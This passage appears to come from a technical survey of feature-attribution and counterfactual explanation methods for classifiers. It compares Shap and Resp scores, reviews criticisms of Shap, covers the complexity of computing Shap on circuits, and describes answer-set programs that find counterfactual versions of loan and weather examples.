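A second experiment used 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. Most features were precise decimal numbers, so the researchers grouped the values into buckets. The features that Resp most often ranked first hardly changed between 10 and 500 buckets, although the computing time rose from under 4 minutes to about 11 hours. Shap's top rankings were spread more evenly across features as the number of buckets grew, because fixing a single precise value left very few matching transactions. With 100 buckets, the Shap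 computation did not finish within 24 hours. The result is useful for choosing between these two implementations, but it mostly reflects the empirical distribution again and does not show that Shap itself is less robust.

### Whether Shap is causal

Bertossi and colleagues object that Shap has "no causal semantics" and note that it can be negative. A negative score does not support the objection, since some causes work against an outcome. If the bank refuses John even though he has little debt, his low debt pushed towards approval, and Shap can show this with a negative score. Resp cannot show it for 0/1 labels.

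The objection is stronger when features are correlated. Suppose a classifier uses only x1, in a population where x2 always equals x1 and each value is equally common. For the entity (1, 1), both features get a Shap score of 1/4 because learning x2 reveals x1, even though changing x2 would not change the classifier's output.

Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum showed in 2020 how to avoid this. Each input of a classifier can be set separately, however the features are related in the world. They therefore fix the features in S by intervention and draw the others from the population without regard to the fixed values. In the example, x1 then gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. When features are independent, this version is identical to the original, so Shap on the product distribution has a causal interpretation. The 2020 experiments used the original version on correlated data, where the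 criticism is fair.

### High scores for irrelevant features

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang raise an objection that does not depend on correlation. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the label. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), they argue that Shap can rate irrelevant features above relevant ones and so mislead people in areas such as medicine. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), they also link their definition to counterfactuals, pointing out that a minimal set of changes that alters the label never includes an irrelevant feature.

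In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that such classifiers exist for any number of features above two or three. One of their examples returns 1 only for the entities (0, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1). The entity (1, 1, 1, 1) gets label 0. Changing any one of its first three features changes the label, and fixing all three at 1 guarantees label 0, so x4 is irrelevant. But if all entities are equally likely, x4 has a Shap score of 0.17, and the others have −0.12 each. Ranking the features by the absolute value of their scores therefore puts the irrelevant one first.

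One can defend Shap here as a reasonable account of how information changes a prediction. The classifier never returns 1 unless x4 is 1, so learning that x4 is 1 makes label 1 more likely, as the positive sign indicates. But this does not help someone who wants to know what to change, which is the question Bertossi starts from. Resp does better in this case. With 0 as the label to explain, it gives the first three features 1/2 each and x4 a score of 0.

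However, the objection also applies to Resp. Consider a classifier that returns 1 if x1 is 1, or if x3 is 1 and x2 is 0. For the entity (1, 1, 1), the value of x1 guarantees the label, so the other two features are irrelevant. Setting x1 to 0 changes the label, and setting x2 to 0 as well changes it back. The label then depends on x3, so x3 has a contingency set of size 2 and, if all entities are equally likely, a Resp score of 1/6. If x1 is 0 in a tenth of the population, x1 scores 1/10 and the irrelevant x3 ranks above it. Shap ranks x1 first under both distributions.

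Resp always gives a relevant feature a positive score, as long as every value has some probability, whereas Shap can give it 0. Resp can also give an irrelevant feature a positive score, but this would be easy to fix for features with two values. If no part of a contingency set were allowed to change the label by itself, only relevant features could be causes. This would also rule out the flipping back and forth that broke the equivalence between causes and diagnoses.

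In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva narrow their earlier criticism to the game that Shap uses and keep the Shapley value. Some of the trouble comes from treating class labels as quantities. On six small decision trees with several classes, the SHAP software rated an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 entities. This never happened when the researchers replaced the class numbers with 1 for "same label" and 0 for "different label". Bertossi's classifiers already use labels of this kind, so they avoid this source of error, but the four-feature example still applies to them.

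In their corrected game, a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the label and 0 otherwise, much as a set of facts is worth 1 if it makes a query true. Irrelevant features then always score 0. For the classifier in the first table, the corrected scores are 2/3 for x1 and 1/6 each for x2 and x3.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compare the corrected scores with those of the SHAP software on eleven data sets. They report "essentially no correlation" between the rankings. That holds for images of handwritten digits, where the average agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0, but not for a small data set on irises, where it was 0.84. The test measures how well SHAP agrees with the critics' own score, so it cannot show which ranking serves users better. The critics quote a defence of SHAP based on its "demonstrated effectiveness"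 and its role in scientific discoveries, and reply that popularity does not establish rigour. They want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on the software.

### Properties before formulas

In a 2020 survey, Bertossi suggests listing desired properties specifically for explanations, which could settle such disputes. One candidate is the critics' condition that a feature should score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Bienvenu and colleagues suggest repairing some of Shap's faults by adapting their measure for database facts, which counts minimal sufficient sets, though the adapted measure would be harder to compute.

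But plausible properties can conflict. Alice's place of origin is relevant in the critics' sense, because changing it to Luxembourg changes the label. So every set of features that guarantees her refusal must include it, and the corrected score cannot rank any other feature above it. This brings back the explanation that Bertossi and colleagues designed Resp to avoid. Anyone listing the properties a score should have must first decide whether rare alternatives should count for less.

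## What logic adds: cheaper computation and reasoning about counterfactuals

Bertossi uses logic for two separate purposes. One is to compute Shap scores quickly, which depends on how the classifier is represented. The other is to reason about counterfactual versions, such as whether John could get the loan while he is still 18.

### Why Shap is hard to compute

An entity's Shap scores add up to its label minus the average label. If all entities are equally likely, the average label is simply the share of entities with label 1, so anyone who can compute the scores can also count those entities. With n two-valued features,

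number of entities with label 1 = 2ⁿ × (label − sum of the Shap scores).

For the three-feature classifier x1 AND (x2 OR x3), the scores of the entity (1, 1, 1) add up to 5/8, so the classifier accepts 8 × (1 − 5/8) = 3 entities: (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1).

Even when a classifier is open-box and its whole formula is known, computing Shap can be hard. Bertossi's 2022 notes give the example of formulas like (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3), which contain no negation and at most two features per bracket. Setting every feature to 1 always satisfies such a formula, but counting all its solutions is #P-hard, and so is computing Shap.

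### Circuits that make it easier

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, identified a large class of classifiers for which Shap takes only polynomial time. Bertossi is one of the four authors. The classifiers are Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and they must meet two conditions:

- They are decomposable, meaning that the inputs of an AND gate never depend on the same feature.
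- They are deterministic, meaning that no two inputs of an OR gate can be 1 at the same time.

The circuit x1 AND (x2 OR x3) is decomposable but not deterministic, because x2 and x3 can both be 1. The circuit x1 AND (x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x3)) gives the same labels and meets both conditions. If the features are independent, one can find its average label in a single pass by multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates. With each feature equal to 1 half the time, this gives 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/8.

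The average label gives only the sum of the Shap scores, though. Computing a single score requires comparing averages over every set of known features, and there are exponentially many such sets. But the Shapley weights depend only on the size of a set, so Arenas and colleagues need only one total for each size. For x1, the totals are 3/8, 1 and 1/2 when zero, one and two other features are known. Multiplying them by the weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding the results gives its Shap score of 11/24. The algorithm builds up such totals gate by gate, without listing the sets.

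Decision trees belong to this class because every entity follows exactly one branch. The result also covers features with more than two values. Lundberg and colleagues had already published a polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees in 2020, but Arenas and colleagues, citing Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues, report that it is incorrect.

At about the same time, Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved more generally that when features are independent, computing Shap and computing the average label are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor and under mild assumptions. Arenas and colleagues acknowledge that this implies their own main positive result. They contribute a more direct algorithm, since the other method has to compute average labels many times.

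Dropping either condition on the circuits makes Shap #P-hard again, and approximation only partly helps. For formulas that are an OR of several ANDs, a fast randomised algorithm can estimate the number of solutions to within any chosen percentage. Arenas and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for Shap, even if the formulas contain no negation. There is also no fast way to tell which of two features has the higher score. Sampling can still estimate a Shap score to within a fixed margin, such as 0.01, but this does not settle which feature ranks higher when two scores are closer than that.

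The positive result also has a price, because it assumes independent features. This is the assumption that gives married six-year-olds a positive probability.

### Compiling a neural network

One can sometimes translate a neural network into a circuit of this kind. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (Bertossi and León, 2023) does this for binary networks, whose inputs, weights and outputs take only two values.

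Their worked example is a network with three inputs, three hidden gates and an output gate. One hidden gate has weights −1, −1 and 1 and a bias of 0.16. Each input is −1 or 1, and the gate switches on if the weighted sum plus the bias is at least 0. This happens exactly when at least two inputs have the same sign as their weights, which is easy to write as a logical formula. Combining and simplifying the formulas for all the gates reduces the network to "at most one input is true". Existing software can then convert this formula into a deterministic and decomposable circuit.

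Some of these steps can take exponential time, although Bertossi and León argue that a parameter that is usually small keeps the time manageable. The steps are needed only once per network, and one can then use the circuit to explain any number of decisions. This is more useful for a bank that applies the same model to thousands of customers than for one that retrains its model every week.

For the experiment, they trained a network with 13 features and one hidden layer of 13 gates to classify blocks of Californian housing as high or low in value. They report that the circuit gives the same Shap scores as the black-box computation and "vastly outperforms" it in speed. But 13 two-valued features allow only 8,192 entities, few enough to store every label in a table. The speed-up on this network matters less than how large a network one can compile in practice.

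### Programs that find counterfactual versions

Faster scores still don't tell John whether he could get the loan at 18. For questions like this, Bertossi uses answer-set programs. Such a program is a list of rules, and a solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of facts that satisfy the rules and contain nothing the rules do not support. Suppose there are three rules:

- e is true.
- If e is true and nothing makes f true, then a or b is true.
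- If b is true, then d is true.

This program has two answer sets, {e, a} and {e, b, d}. The "or" creates alternatives, and each answer set contains one of them along with its consequences.

Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, designs programs in which each answer set describes a counterfactual version of an entity. He calls them counterfactual intervention programs. His main example is a textbook decision tree for whether to play tennis. It returns 1, for yes, if the weather is sunny with normal humidity, if it is overcast, or if it is rainy with weak wind. Otherwise it returns 0. The entity (sunny, normal, weak) gets label 1, and the program looks for changes that lead to label 0:

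1. Start with the original entity.
2. If the current version has label 1, change the value of one feature. An "or" in the rule lets different answer sets change different features.
3. Repeat this until the label is 0, without ever returning to the original entity.
4. List the features that differ from the original and count them.

Bertossi reports two essentially different answer sets.

| Counterfactual version | Features changed | Number of changes |
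|---|---|---|
| (sunny, high, weak) | humidity | 1 |
| (rain, normal, strong) | outlook and wind | 2 |

Responsibility is 1 divided by the number of changes, so humidity gets 1, and outlook and wind get 1/2 each.

The printed rules seem to allow further answer sets with unnecessary changes. For example, the program can change the wind to strong, which leaves the label at 1, and then change the humidity to high. These answer sets do not affect responsibility as Bertossi defines it in this article, because he counts only minimal sets of changes, meaning those in which no smaller part could change the label.

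This definition is stricter than the one behind Resp, and under it irrelevant features always score 0.

Adding weak constraints limits the results to the best explanations. An answer set may violate a weak constraint, but the solver keeps only the answer sets with the fewest violations. Bertossi adds one weak constraint per feature, which an answer set violates if it changes that feature. This leaves only the answer set for (sunny, high, weak).

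One can also ask whether something holds in some answer set or in all of them. John's question is of the first kind, and the answer is yes, because the copy of him who earns 80K and lives in Brooklyn is still 18. The bank might ask whether his income changes in every counterfactual copy. It doesn't, because the 25-year-old copy has the same income as John. The weak constraints must be off for John's question, or the solver would discard the Brooklyn copy, which needs two changes, and the result would wrongly imply that he has to wait until he is 25.

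### Adding knowledge about the world

To model a region where rain and strong wind never occur together, Bertossi adds one rule forbidding the combination to the tennis program, and reports that only the counterfactual (sunny, high, weak) remains. Outlook and wind then no longer belong to any minimal set of changes, so their responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0, while humidity's stays at 1.

The unnecessary changes matter here. The version (sunny, high, strong) does not break the new rule, and it differs from the original in two features, one of which is wind. Bertossi suggests finding lower responsibilities by asking for the number of changes in some answer set. Without a check for minimality, this method would still give wind a responsibility of 1/2.

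The same article describes another way to use such knowledge, which is to condition the probability distribution on the rule. Forbidden records then get probability 0, and the probabilities of the others grow in proportion. This also works for scores that average over a population. If all twelve possible weather records are equally likely, the Resp scores are 1/2 for humidity, 1/4 for wind and 1/6 for outlook. After conditioning, humidity still has 1/2 and the other two have 0, so the two approaches agree on which features matter.

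Conditioning the feature distribution on a rule that x1 and x2 are always equal makes the features dependent, so Shap can give credit to a feature that the classifier ignores. The fast algorithm for computing Shap scores on circuits also no longer applies, because it needs independent features.

The answer-set program changes one value at a time, and Bertossi's weather rule also applies to the intermediate versions. If the rule about x1 and x2 also applied to them, the program could never get from (1, 1) to (0, 0), because it would have to pass through a forbidden record. Applying the rule only to final versions would solve this. Bertossi proposes comparing the two approaches in experiments, which seems worthwhile because they can behave so differently.

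### Changes a person can make

Many counterfactual versions of an applicant are useless as advice, such as the one in Bertossi's 2022 notes that changes the applicant's name from John to Elon. A version is actionable if the applicant could bring it about, for example by earning slightly more. A rule can forbid versions in which the applicant gets younger. If the program then finds that being seven years older would lead to approval, the bank can tell the applicant to wait, though such a long wait may be impractical.

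But an explanation can be important without being actionable. In another of Bertossi's examples, a moving company's classifier rejects Mary, who is 28, weighs 160 pounds and can lift heavy objects. Changing only her gender to male gets her the job. A rule against changing gender would hide the fact that Mary, or her lawyer, most needs. It is therefore safer to let the program find all the counterfactual versions and mark the actionable ones, as Bertossi also suggests.

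Bertossi cites work by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues on recourse, meaning what people can do to reverse a decision. They object that changing values in a record ignores how the same changes in real life would affect the person's other features. If John moves to Brooklyn for a job that pays 80K, his rent may go up, and his debt with it. The bank might then refuse him again, even though the classifier approves a record with his new income and address but his old debt.

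Logical rules can deal with this only in part. They can state fixed consequences, such as Bertossi's rule in Mary's example that men who weigh over 100 pounds and are under 70 count as able to lift, so changing gender can also change another feature. But nobody can write a rule for how much debt John will have after moving, because that depends on chance and on John. A rule that forbids a combination of values also doesn't specify which value causes the other. Good advice would require a causal model of the applicants, which is much more than a model of the classifier.

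The objection is weaker when John only wants to know why the bank refused him. The classifier used only his record, so changing the record is the right test.

### How far the programs have come

The published programs are small demonstrations. The tennis example has three features and twelve possible records, and Bertossi's other complete programs are no larger. The article gives no running times. Bertossi calls the approach a "conceptual and generic specification basis" and concedes that considering every combination of values may be impractical.

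The tennis example does not need an answer-set program either. The tree has two branches that lead to "no", one for sunny weather with high humidity and one for rain with strong wind. Comparing the original entity with each branch gives the two sets of changes in the table. The same method is fast for any decision tree, because the number of branches cannot exceed the size of the tree.

Bertossi argues that rules are easier to add to a logical specification than to ordinary code. This is plausible when many rules interact, but less convincing for a single rule about rain and wind, which an ordinary program that loops over twelve records could enforce with one extra line.

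For classifiers in general, even the simple responsibility score is intractable. Bertossi shows this by turning a database into an entity, with one feature per fact that is 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it is not. The classifier returns 1 when a fixed query is true. A feature's responsibility is then the same as the responsibility of the corresponding fact, and for some queries it is NP-complete to decide whether this exceeds a given threshold. (The theorem measures difficulty relative to the size of the whole population, which looks like a slip, because trying every entity would then count as fast. The argument works if one measures by the number of features.)

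Answer-set programs at least do not make the problem harder. Programs that use "or" can in general express problems beyond NP, but Bertossi shows that one can rewrite the counterfactual programs without it, which reduces their complexity to that of the problem itself. The counterfactual programs can also call a black-box classifier written in Python or include an open-box classifier as rules. Bertossi suggests compiling neural networks into circuits and including those as rules, which would connect the two uses of logic.

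The most serious limit is that the programs compute only the simple version of responsibility, which misleads in Alice's case. Resp and Shap need averages over a population, which ordinary answer-set systems are not designed to compute. Bertossi suggests probabilistic extensions of answer-set programming for this, but the published programs do not use them.
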